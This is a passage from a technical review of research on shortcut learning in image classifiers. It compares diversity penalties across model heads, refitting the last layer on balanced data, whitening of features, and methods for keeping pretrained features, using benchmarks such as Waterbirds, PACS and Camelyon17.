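| 32 with the penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 76.9 |
| 96 with the penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 78.5 |
| Upper bound: only one block informative in training | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 83.9 |

Without the penalty, all 32 networks learned the handwritten digit and essentially nothing else. Standard regularisers barely helped. Dropout, the best of them, averaged 65.3%, where guessing gives 50%. The penalty closed about three quarters of the gap to the upper bound with 96 models and about two thirds with 32, which is the fair comparison with the seeds.

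These averages combine scores from different models, because Teney and colleagues used oracle selection, choosing the best model for each block by its accuracy on the test data. The models were specialists. In a detailed breakdown of runs with 32 models, the best model on house numbers scored 79.3% there and between 51% and 52.2% on the other three test sets. It averaged 58.5% across all four, less than a plain digit detector. The experiment is strong evidence that training with the penalty can find patterns that training with different seeds misses, but turning those patterns into one good classifier is a separate problem.

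Training the models simultaneously mattered a great deal. Teney and colleagues had first trained them one after another, each to differ from those before it. Every new model then used another pixel of the handwritten digit, and even in a very long series, none used the other blocks. This is also a reason for caution about the simplicity argument, since a model can differ from the default one without learning anything of interest.

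### Heads on frozen ResNets

Two further experiments in the paper use a pretrained backbone. Biased Activity Recognition (BAR) is a set of photographs of six activities. The training images show each activity in a typical setting, such as climbing on rock, and the test images show it elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. Teney and colleagues trained 64 heads on frozen ResNet-50 features.

PACS contains seven kinds of object in four visual styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three styles, test on the fourth and repeat this for each style. Teney and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the three training styles, then froze it and trained 64 heads on its features. To check whether a head chosen on PACS also worked on other data, they took the best head from the run with paintings as the test style and applied it, without further training, to two object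 classes in another image collection, VLCS.

| Test | Model evaluated | Different seeds | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | Best of 64 (oracle selection) | 64.9 | 67.1 |
| BAR | Ensemble of all 64 | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| PACS | Best of 64 (oracle selection) | 82.9 | 84.2 |
| PACS | Ensemble of all 64 | 82.0 | 82.5 |
| VLCS | Best head on PACS test images | 74.57 | 79.66 |

The BAR and PACS figures are accuracies in per cent, and the VLCS figures are AUC scores multiplied by 100.

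On BAR, even the average head improved, from 62.0% to 64.4%, although a push for variety might be expected to produce as many worse heads as better ones. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the default head already being at the simple end of the range. The other heads are therefore more complex, which happens to be better on this dataset. They stress that this won't hold everywhere. BAR's labels would suit a place-recognition task just as well, and the same heads would presumably do worse on that task.

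Diversity accounts for only part of the improvement on BAR. Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 64 heads with penalties that do not compare heads. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores, and Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the length of each head's own gradient, each produced a best head with 67.0% accuracy, a tenth of a point below the diversity penalty and well within the variation between runs. The gap was slightly larger for the ensembles, which reached 66.1% with the diversity penalty and 65.2% with spectral decoupling. Spectral decoupling therefore achieved about two of the three points that the ensemble gained with the diversity penalty, without comparing heads.

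The ensemble figure doesn't require choosing a best head, but it too depends on test data. Teney and colleagues set the strength of every penalty on BAR by accuracy on the OOD test set, because they found no other reliable way to set it. The comparison between penalties is fair, since all of them had this advantage, but someone without OOD data would have to choose the strength without that guidance.

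On PACS the best head gained 2.4 points on cartoons, 1.4 on paintings, 1.1 on sketches and nothing on photographs, where accuracy was already 96.2%. Averaging the penalised heads' predictions gave 82.5%, slightly less than the 82.9% of a head picked at random. Teney and colleagues also chose when to stop fine-tuning the ResNet-18 by its accuracy on the test style. This makes the absolute accuracies optimistic, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two columns of the table, because both benefit.

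The VLCS result is the paper's best evidence that oracle selection on PACS wasn't merely picking heads that scored well by chance. There would be no reason to expect such a head to do better on a second dataset, and this one improved by five points. The result is fragile, though. The score dropped back to 74.51 when Teney and colleagues added spectral decoupling to the diversity penalty, and they give no spread across runs for any VLCS score.

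The gain was sixteen points on collages but only one to three points on BAR and PACS, which suggests that a pretrained backbone removes most of the benefit. These experiments can't establish that, because the data changed along with the backbone. The collages contain one very easy pattern, whereas the cues in the natural images are probably closer in difficulty.

### Fewer models, closer to natural data

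The follow-up makes that missing comparison and fixes a weakness of the penalty. On collages, the original method needs dozens of models because perpendicular gradients are too easy to obtain. Suppose an input consists of a shape $s$ and a pixel $n$ that is 0 in every real image. The models $s+n$ and $s-n$ have perpendicular gradients, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, but both output $s$ on real images. On the collages, models trained with the penalty alone often relied on one or a few isolated pixels.

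*Predicting is not Understanding* therefore confines the gradients to directions in which natural data vary. It learns those directions from unlabelled images, using either principal component analysis or a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. If $P$ keeps only the part of a gradient that lies along natural directions, the additional loss is

$$\lVert P(\nabla_x f)-\nabla_x f\rVert_2^2.$$

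In the example, $P$ sets the second entry to zero. The models $s+n$ and $s-n$ each have a loss of 1, while the model $s$ has a loss of 0. Once training has removed the useless entry from both $s+n$ and $s-n$, their gradients are the same, and the diversity penalty can force a real difference between them.

On collages, eight models trained this way reached an average best accuracy of 76.2%. A final stage of training, without the penalty and mainly on the pixels each model was most sensitive to, raised this to 84.8%, against an upper bound of 85.5%. With the original penalty, eight models reached 64.2%, and it took 128 to reach 79.2%. The new constraint worked well with 4 to 24 models, but accuracy declined with more. This fits the estimate that the collages vary in about 24 independent directions, since a 25th model's gradient could not then be perpendicular to all the others.

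The 64.2% is hard to reconcile with the 73.7% that eight models reached with the same penalty in the original paper. The follow-up shrank the images more smoothly, evened out their contrast and used a smaller network with a single hidden layer of eight units. Some combination of these differences probably explains the gap of almost ten points. If so, the penalty's success with few models depends on choices that look minor.

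The fix also relies more on outside information than the original method does. For the collages, the unlabelled images included the test sets, in which the blocks no longer agree. Those images provide evidence that the blocks can vary separately, which the training set lacks. A practitioner would need unlabelled images from the new setting, or at least a broad collection that resembles it.

With this method, the follow-up repeated the collage experiment on a frozen ResNet-18. Ordinary heads again learned only the handwritten digit and averaged 62.6%. The penalty and the new constraint together brought the average above 80%, with an upper bound of 95.1%. So a frozen backbone doesn't by itself prevent a large gain. The features came from a middle layer that keeps an 8 by 8 grid of positions, which probably helped because heads could separate the blocks by location. In the BAR and PACS experiments,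 the backbone averages each feature over the whole image, so the penalty can compare heads only by which kinds of feature they use.

Results on more realistic data vary. For yes-or-no questions about photographs, *Predicting is not Understanding* trained models on frozen image features and tested them on questions with rare answers. The accuracy of the best of 16 models rose from 67.3% to 69.6% with the penalty and to 71.5% with both constraints. On the full set of questions, with three models, accuracy on rare answers dropped from 35.6% to 35.2% or 33.8%, depending on the set-up.

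The clearest test of linear heads uses Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue in which the task is to recognise tumours in images from hospitals not in the training data. The backbones are ten networks that other researchers had trained on this task with different seeds. An ordinary linear head on the features of one backbone had 68.4% accuracy at the test hospitals. The best of 12 penalised heads had 74.6%, or 82.5% with the constraint and a final round of training.

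That backbone was a favourable case. Across all ten backbones, the penalty alone raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points (range −1.5 to +6.2), and the full method raised it by 6.8 points (range +0.9 to +15.1). Accuracy with ordinary heads ranged from 60.2% to 78.5% depending on the backbone, so changing the backbone seed could matter more than adding the penalty. All these figures use oracle selection on images from the test hospitals.

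Even so, the Camelyon17 result, unlike the larger gains on collages, shows that the networks' features already contained useful information that their own final layers didn't use. The backbones were frozen and the heads were linear, so whatever the better heads used could be extracted with a weighted sum of the existing features.

### Later descriptions and uses

Later papers sometimes describe the original method inaccurately. Addepalli and colleagues present it as multiple linear classifiers on a pretrained network. In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) also calls the heads linear and adds that the method fails without the pretrained model.

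The original paper uses heads with two hidden layers, and the follow-up uses linear ones. The difference matters because a hidden layer lets a head combine features in ways that a weighted sum can't, and because the penalty reduces to a condition on the weights only when the heads are linear. The claim about failure conflicts with the collage experiment, where the penalty achieved its largest gain on networks that started from random weights. The experiments in the relevant thesis chapter test Yunis's own methods for making networks differ, such as blocking the weight directions that earlier networks used, rather than the input-gradient penalty.

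A weaker version of the claim is reasonable, because the penalty has been shown to work without a backbone only at a very small scale. The networks in the collage experiment are tiny, and the follow-up's rerun with eight of them barely improved on the digit detector. Neither paper uses the penalty to train a full-size image network from random weights.

Two papers also put many heads on one frozen backbone, but use them to recognise unfamiliar inputs rather than to find a better classifier. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) pushes the weights of 32 heads towards orthogonality, on a frozen language model, DistilBERT, as well as on image networks. For linear heads, orthogonal weights are equivalent to perpendicular feature gradients. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains the heads to agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere,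 without using feature gradients.

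## The case that the backbone already holds the needed features

On Camelyon17, linear heads with better weights outperformed ordinary heads on the same features. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that this is typical. They think ordinary training learns the core feature along with the spurious one, and the network fails because its last layer gives the spurious one too much weight. If they are right, replacing the linear head is enough, and the backbone needs no diversity training. Replacing the head takes minutes on one graphics card, even for a dataset the size of ImageNet.

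### Waterbirds with the background removed

Their main evidence comes from an extension of their experiment with different versions of Waterbirds, which used ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also tested each network on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Usual test images | Birds on grey |
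|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds balanced | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% of backgrounds match the bird | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| All backgrounds match the bird | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row had no exceptions in its training data, yet on grey it scores within 1.5 points of a network trained on birds alone. It must therefore have kept the information that separates the two kinds of bird.

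Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a whole image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a positive score means "waterbird", a gull contributes +2 and a forest contributes −3. The gull then scores +2 on a grey background, which is correct, and −1 in the forest, which is wrong. A head that gave the background a third of its current weight would score the gull in the forest +1, which is correct.

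When a network is trained to classify the background instead of the bird, the bird becomes the shortcut. On this task, a network trained only on images where bird and background matched had 36.1% worst-group accuracy on the usual images and 92.7% on backgrounds alone. These results are similar to those for classifying birds, so the two features are probably about equally easy for a pretrained ResNet-50, which makes Waterbirds a mild test of simplicity bias.

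The last row of the table suggests that the shortcut doesn't explain every error. A network trained on grey backgrounds couldn't learn to associate water with waterbirds, but it scores only 75.2% on the usual images, about the same as the standard network.

### Deep feature reweighting

Deep feature reweighting is the repair that follows from this diagnosis. Kirichenko and colleagues carry it out as follows.

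1. They train the whole network in the ordinary way on the biased training set, without labels for the spurious feature.
2. They discard the head and freeze the backbone.
3. They take a small second dataset, choose equally many images from every combination of label and spurious feature, and compute the backbone's features for them.
4. They rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fit a new linear head by logistic regression. An $\ell_1$ penalty, which charges for the sum of the absolute weights, sets many of them to exactly zero.
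5. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The balanced images normally come from the validation set. On Waterbirds, its two smallest groups contain 133 images each, so each fit has only 532 images to set 2,048 weights and a constant. The method therefore needs a penalty that drops features. The same images are far too few to retrain the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained all layers on them from scratch, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%.

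They tested the method on three more datasets. The CelebA task is to predict whether a celebrity is blond, and only 1% of the training images show blond men. The MultiNLI task is to predict whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words too often indicate a contradiction. The CivilComments task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and toxicity correlates with mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. Group DRO in the table is the worst-group training method of Sagawa and colleagues. All figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

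| Dataset | Ordinary training | Head refitted | Group DRO | Ordinary training, no exceptions | Same backbone, head refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 31.9 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 21.7 | 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 66.0 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 8.4 | 66.5 |

A new linear head does about as well as Group DRO on three of the four datasets and somewhat worse on MultiNLI. It lowers average accuracy somewhat, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds. The last two columns are the strongest evidence for the view, because the backbone's training data there contained no exceptions, although the head's training data contained some.

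### Backgrounds and texture on ImageNet

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, so Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted the head of an ordinary ImageNet network, using a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. A head trained on the original photographs classified about 92% of objects correctly on a black background and 86% on a random one. Refitting on images with random backgrounds improved accuracy on both backgrounds and on objects pasted onto paintings. When they mixed the original photographs into the refitting data, accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly.

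The results for texture are less favourable. ImageNet networks tend to recognise objects by texture, whereas people rely on shape. Shape bias is the share of images that a network classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict. A standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4%. Refitting the head on ImageNet pictures with their texture painted over raised it to 34.0% but reduced ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Refitting on both kinds of picture gave a shape bias of 30.6% and an accuracy of 74.5%.

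Training the whole network on the painted pictures raised its shape bias to 81.4%, and a new head alone achieves only about a fifth of that increase. Reweighting can bring out shape information already in the backbone, but the backbone evidently contains much less of it than it could.

### The choice of backbone

If robust training methods work by teaching a network better features, their advantage over ordinary training should remain after every network's head is refitted. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 68.8% worst-group accuracy and Group DRO reached 90.6%. After refitting, they reached 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no robust training method kept an advantage of more than one or two points. The best Group DRO networks also gained almost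 nothing from a new head, which suggests Group DRO had mainly learned good weights for the last layer.

Changing the backbone made a larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 networks on Waterbirds and found that those with the best accuracy on ordinary data also had the best worst-group accuracy after refitting the head. A large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, reached 97.2% worst-group accuracy with ordinary training and a refitted head.

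They warn against reading too much into that figure. A ConvNeXt whose backbone had not been trained on Waterbirds reached 94% with only a new head, and fine-tuning raised this to just 94.3%. Its pretraining data, the 22,000-category version of ImageNet, include many of the same bird species as classes. A high score on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence of what a network learns from training on it.

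Their comparison covers Group DRO and two ways of reweighting the training data. It weakens the general case for robust training of the backbone, but it does not test diversity training, which they list among the methods that might still improve on ordinary features.

### Where the core features come from

The claim that ordinary training learns the core feature could refer to pretraining or to training on the biased task. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the effects of these two stages by leaving out one at a time. The table gives the worst-group accuracy (in per cent) after refitting.

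| How the backbone was trained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the task | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| The task only, from random weights | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |

On Waterbirds, nearly all the features the head needs come from ImageNet pretraining. The training set has fewer than 5,000 images, and a network that starts from random weights learns little about birds from them. The result without exceptions mainly shows that fine-tuning on biased data does not erase the pretrained features. CelebA is much larger, and a network can learn most of the features the head needs from the task itself.

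One test used networks without pretraining and composite pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. Each picture had an easy digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half, showing another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When the halves always agreed in training, ordinary networks had 0% worst-group accuracy. Refitting the head still gave good accuracy on the bottom half when it showed digits or clothing, but not vehicles.

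A control experiment casts doubt on whether this result shows that the network had learned about clothing. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the easy digits alone, then fitted a head to read the bottom half from its features. This head reached 92.5% on the harder digits, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. The network had never been trained on clothing, so its general-purpose edge and stroke detectors were presumably enough to tell a coat from a dress. Networks trained on composites that always agreed did no better than this control on clothing and vehicles, but showed a clear gain on the harder digits, from 92% to 99%.

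When exceptions made up 1% or 5% of the training data, the composite networks beat the control on all three kinds of image. So ordinary training from random weights learns the core feature when the data includes a few exceptions. The evidence is much weaker when there are none, which is the case diversity penalties are intended for.

### Heads trained on biased data

Refitting the head works because the balanced data show which feature predicts the label. If shape and background always agree in the training set, a few balanced images are enough to distinguish them, because a head that uses the background gets half of those images wrong. Logistic regression therefore picks shape. The experiment shows that shape is available in the features, but not that anyone would have found it without the balanced images.

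The direct test is to train a linear head on the biased data and see which features it uses. Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, did this for 18 networks, some with more than one kind of pretraining. They trained only the heads on Waterbirds, using the standard training set, in which 5% of the images are exceptions to the bias.

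Backbones pretrained only on ImageNet reached between 57.8% and 69.7% worst-group accuracy. Networks pretrained on SWAG, a far larger collection of photographs labelled by hashtag, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet did much better. Among these, the vision transformers reached 77.8%, 87.1% and 90.1%, from smallest to largest. The largest, ViT-H-14, slightly exceeded the 89.2% that Mehta and colleagues quote for Group DRO with a ResNet-50. Training on ImageNet's bird classes can't fully explain these results, because the weaker backbones were trained on ImageNet too.

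This is the best support for the view that no diversity is needed anywhere. With a good enough backbone, an ordinary head mostly learns to identify the bird without extra help. However, Mehta and colleagues used group labels on validation images to choose the learning rate and weight decay, so the method does rely on some outside information.

The head leaves many of the features in weaker backbones unused. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) tested both kinds of head on the image-and-text backbone CLIP. The table compares its results with those for ResNet-50, again as percentage worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

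| Backbone | Head trained on biased data | Head trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 69.7 (Mehta and colleagues) | 88.2 (Izmailov and colleagues) |
| CLIP, ResNet | 61.4 | 80.4 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 72.3 | 85.7 |

The columns differ by 13 to 19 points, which is roughly how much a better head could gain on these backbones with no change to the features. This difference would probably be larger if the training set had no exceptions.

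The training algorithm can also change the resulting head. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) notes that SGD can produce drastically different linear heads on the same frozen features, some with higher worst-group accuracy.

### Why an ordinary head underuses the core feature

Addepalli and colleagues accept that the features are present and ask why the head makes little use of them. Their explanation starts from the coloured-digit network, where they found that most features repeated the same information, colour. When some linear head can classify every training image correctly, gradient training approaches the max-margin head, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights that still gives every image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This head relies most on the information that is repeated across the most features.

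In their toy dataset, the colour $c$ and the shape $s$ each equal the label, +1 or −1, plus noise of at most 0.5. With one copy of each, the max-margin weights are both 1. If the backbone stores colour $d$ times and shape once, all $d+1$ weights become $2/(d+1)$. With nine copies of colour, each weight is 0.2, so colour gets a total weight of 1.8 and shape gets 0.2. If an object labelled +1 has $s=1$ but $c=-1$, it scores $0.2-1.8=-1.6$, so the classifier confidently gets it wrong.

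Their remedy is an additional loss that they call the feature reconstruction regularizer. A second, small map tries to rebuild the backbone's features $f(x)$ from the head's output scores, and the loss measures how badly it does:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert f(x)-T(W^\top f(x))\rVert,$$

where $W$ holds the head's weights and $T$ is the second map. A head that ignores shape gives $T$ nothing from which to rebuild the shape features. In the toy dataset, the loss makes the total weight on colour equal to the weight on shape, however many copies of colour there are.

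That removes the bias towards colour without creating one towards shape. The object with the wrong colour now scores 0, which favours neither answer. The loss doesn't specify which feature defines the task.

Addepalli and colleagues measured both the features and the head on a ten-class dataset in which every image pairs a digit with a photograph. One network processes the digit, another processes the photograph, and a linear head takes the features of both as input. They replaced the digit's features with their average to measure how well a head can use the photograph.

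| What they trained | Accuracy from the photograph, % |
|---|---|
| New head, ordinary loss | 52.7 |
| New head, with its weight vectors pushed towards perpendicular | 52.9 |
| New head, reconstruction loss | 59.1 |
| New head, digits shuffled so that only the photograph is informative | 65.1 |
| Whole network, digits shuffled | 88.5 |

The head accounts for about 12 points of the shortfall, which is the difference between the first and fourth rows. The reconstruction loss recovers about half of that without any balanced data. But no new linear head on these features recovered the 23-point difference between the fourth and fifth rows, so in this case the features account for more of the shortfall than the head does.

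Addepalli and colleagues then fixed the head and trained the backbone with the same loss, which raised accuracy based on the photograph to 68.1%. A head fitted to the new features with shuffled digits reached 77.4%, up from 65.1% with the old features, so the backbone had learned features that it previously lacked. On DomainBed, a benchmark that combines five collections of images from varied settings, average accuracy rose from 63.3% to 65.7% with a new head, and to 66.8% when the backbone was trained as well.

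*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* offers a simpler remedy based on nearly the same explanation. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the features along their $k$-th principal direction, and $v_k$ the head's weight on that direction after rescaling it to variance 1. The squared size of the head's weights is then

$$\lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

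A head can use a high-variance direction with small weights, so keeping the weights small biases the head toward such directions. Nine identical copies of a feature have nine times the variance of a single copy along their common direction, so the bias toward copied features is a special case.

Whitening rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. A max-margin head on whitened features in effect minimises the average squared score instead of the squared weights, and copying a feature doesn't change the scores. In the toy dataset above, whitening again gives colour and shape equal total weight.

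On a fine-tuned ResNet-50, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of linear probes on Waterbirds by 13.5 points without using group labels at any stage. It also helped significantly on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where negation words may not be a high-variance feature and sometimes help with the task. Whitening also improved deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds, so the accuracy of a refitted head can understate what the features contain.

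Whitening is a serious alternative to a diversity penalty on frozen features. It trains one head instead of dozens, so there is no need to select among heads. However, it only helps when the spurious feature has higher variance than the core feature. If the core feature has higher variance, whitening pushes the head toward the spurious feature.

### Tests on current backbones

Most of this evidence dates from 2022 and concerns ResNet-50, but more recent backbones support part of the argument. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for linear heads trained on frozen features using ordinary ImageNet images. DINOv3 scored about one point higher than its predecessor, DINOv2, on ordinary ImageNet images, 10 points higher on artistic renderings of the same classes and 13 points higher on objects in unusual positions and settings. Changing the backbone therefore made an ordinary head much more robust.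 However, ImageNet is not built around one dominant shortcut, so these results provide little evidence about the case where two features always agree.

Training method seems to matter as well as scale. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compared three vision transformers and found that DINO, which learns without labels, relied least on image regions outside the object.

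*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* tested whether the features of backbones trained on images and captions separate object from background. The test compared the feature vector of each of 300,000 composites, made by pasting an object onto a background, with the sum of the vectors for its object and background. The cosine similarity averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, against 0.66 for DINOv2, all using similar base-size transformers. If a feature vector is nearly the sum of a bird vector and a background vector, a linear head should be able to use the bird vector and ignore the background.

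These backbones are usually applied through zero-shot classification, in which a user writes a caption for each class and the model picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. The caption vectors act as an untrained head. Zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 51.3% for CLIP and 50.9% for SigLIP 2. For the CLIP transformer in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations*, it was 35.7%, compared with 72.3% and 85.7% for the two trained heads, so the head alone can change the result by 50 points. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) reports that the background also affects confidence, measured as the margin by which frozen vision-language models prefer one answer on Waterbirds.

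*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) repeated the background-removal test on a newer type of classifier that works with segmented regions of an image. Worst-group accuracy on 1,000 Waterbirds images was 70.5% with all regions, 78.1% with the foreground alone and 30.3% with the background alone. Removing the background improved accuracy, as it did in 2022, but by under eight points, compared with the twenty Kirichenko and colleagues found. The classifier selected the foreground regions itself, and they may include some background.

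Heads trained on stronger backbones still learn shortcuts. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) identifies these shortcuts by comparing a classifier's weights with word vectors in the same feature space. The shortcuts it found persisted when the whole network was fine-tuned and carried over to other recent backbones. Exploiting them reduced accuracy on the tested ImageNet classes by up to 95%.

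### No diversity, or diversity only in the heads

The conclusion that diversity training is unnecessary altogether is easy to confuse with the narrower conclusion that the backbone doesn't need it but the heads might.

The first conclusion holds when balanced data are available, because logistic regression can then find the right head directly. It also roughly holds when the backbone is strong and the training set contains some exceptions. Mehta and colleagues obtained 90.1% in that setting, so a set of diverse heads could add at most ten points.

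Without exceptions or balanced data, decodability supports only the second conclusion. The problem is then underspecification, which Teney and colleagues designed their method to address. Their method assumes that the frozen features already contain the core feature, and the results of Kirichenko and colleagues support this assumption. The remaining task is to identify the right head, and balanced labels are one way to do that.

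## The case that the representation itself must be diversified

If a backbone turns two images into the same feature vector, each head on it gives both images the same output. Suppose again that shape $s$ and background $b$ are each +1 or −1, and that the backbone computes the single feature $h=s+b$. A gull in a forest and a landbird on a lake then both have $h=0$, so no number of heads can tell them apart, even with a diversity penalty.

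A backbone is more likely to encode a feature weakly than to lose it. Let the features be $h_1=b$ and $h_2=b+0.01s$. The linear head $100(h_2-h_1)$ cancels the background and returns $s$. But if each feature carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the head magnifies that noise to a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is larger than the signal. If the noise is Gaussian, the head identifies the bird correctly only about 76% of the time.

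Researchers who want to diversify the representation argue that real backbones have this problem often enough to matter. The evidence is mixed, partly because several of the studies show only that the features contain a shortcut, and those features may also contain the core feature.

### How noise affects what a network learns

Deep feature reweighting, which refits the head on balanced data, assumes that a network trained on biased data still represents the core feature well. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) finds that whether this assumption holds depends on the amounts of core noise and spurious noise. Core noise is the randomness in the label once the core feature is known, for instance because annotators mislabelled some birds. Spurious noise is the randomness in the spurious feature once the label is known, such as the 5% of Waterbirds images with the wrong background.

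Their theorems concern a regression problem in which

$$y=x_1\beta+\epsilon_{\text{core}},\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}y\gamma^\top+\epsilon_{\text{spu}} & \text{in training}\\ \epsilon_{\text{spu}} & \text{in the new setting.}\end{cases}$$

Here $x_1$ holds the core inputs, $x_2$ holds the spurious ones, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed unit vectors. In training, $x_2$ is a noisy copy of the label, but in the new setting it is pure noise. The network has two linear layers. The first computes a small number of features and serves as the backbone, and the second is the head. Ye and colleagues train both layers on unlimited biased data, with infinitely small gradient steps, and then refit the head in the new setting.

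In training, the network has two noisy measurements of the same label, and the squared error is lowest when it weights them according to how reliable they are. The core feature gets the weight

$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

and the spurious feature gets $1-\alpha$, where $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ are the variances of the two kinds of noise.

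The smallest version has one core input of variance 1, one spurious input and a single learned feature, so the refitted head can only rescale that feature.

| | Core feature less noisy | Core feature noisier |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of core noise | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Variance of spurious noise | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Learned feature | $0.8x_1+0.2x_2$ | $0.2x_1+0.8x_2$ |
| Lowest possible squared error in the new setting | 0.10 | 0.40 |
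| Squared error after refitting the head | 0.12 | 1.02 |

In the right-hand column, a head that restored $x_1$ to full strength would have to multiply the feature by 5, which would also scale $x_2$, now useless, to four times its original size. The best head multiplies the feature by about 1.9, and its error is still two and a half times the minimum. This refitted head does only somewhat better than always guessing zero, which would give an error of 1.4.

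The general theorems follow the same pattern. When the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after refitting eventually comes within a factor of $1+\eta_{\text{core}}^2/\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ of the minimum. This factor is 1.25 in the left-hand column. When the core noise is larger, Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that grows with the ratio of the two variances.

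This lower bound depends on the network having few features. If the network in the example had kept $x_2$ as a second feature, the head could have subtracted it and recovered $x_1$ exactly. The proof excludes this case by assuming that no combination of the learned features cancels the core inputs. A backbone with 2,048 features, many of them redundant, may contain such a combination.

The formula is also undefined in the case that diversity penalties were designed for. If every background matches its bird and every label is right, both variances are zero and $\alpha$ is 0/0. The good results that Kirichenko and colleagues got on Waterbirds without exceptions therefore don't contradict the formula. But if some birds have the wrong label and the background still matches the label perfectly, $\alpha$ is zero, and the best solution on the training data does not use the bird.

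### Fine-tuning with noisy labels

The theorems compare the learned features with the best possible ones. Experiments give mixed answers on whether training leaves the learned features worse than the pretrained ones. Ye and colleagues took ResNets pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on data with some of the labels flipped. They then refitted the head and compared it with a head fitted to the original pretrained features.

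The experiments used 25 combinations of noise on composites of a CIFAR-10 photograph (core) and a handwritten digit (spurious). Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 6.7 points where the photograph was the less noisy half, and lowered it by as much as 12 points where the photograph was much noisier. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with clean labels but lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% core noise. It was already harmful at 6% core noise, just above the 5% spurious noise. On CelebA, the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 but did not disappear, even though the core noise of 10% exceeded the spurious noise of 6%.

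*Freeze then Train* prevents the biased labels from changing some of the features. It uses principal component analysis, which needs no labels, to find the main directions of variation in the pretrained features, then freezes them. A second copy of the backbone supplies the remaining features and trains as usual. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent, after refitting the head. The groups here are the two backgrounds, so the figures are not comparable with those for four groups.

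| Core noise | All features trained | A quarter frozen | Half frozen | All frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 93.2 |
| 6% | 90.8 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| 10% | 87.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 93.1 |

A mixture of frozen and trained features is the safest choice, which supports diversifying the representation. The last column is almost equally strong evidence against it. With noisy labels, the pretrained features alone did as well as any mixture, so on Waterbirds the method mainly preserves features that pretraining had already supplied. The composites provide better evidence for diversity, because freezing a quarter of the features there raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 78.1%, averaged over the 25 settings.

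### Shortcuts in pretrained features

Two studies of CLIP examine the features directly. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rewrite each image's feature vector as a weighted sum of a few word vectors. CLIP places images and text in the same space, so they can use a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases. An image of a beach might become a weighted sum of "sand", "waves" and "sunny". They allow only positive weights and penalise using many concepts, and typically end up with 5 to 20 per image.

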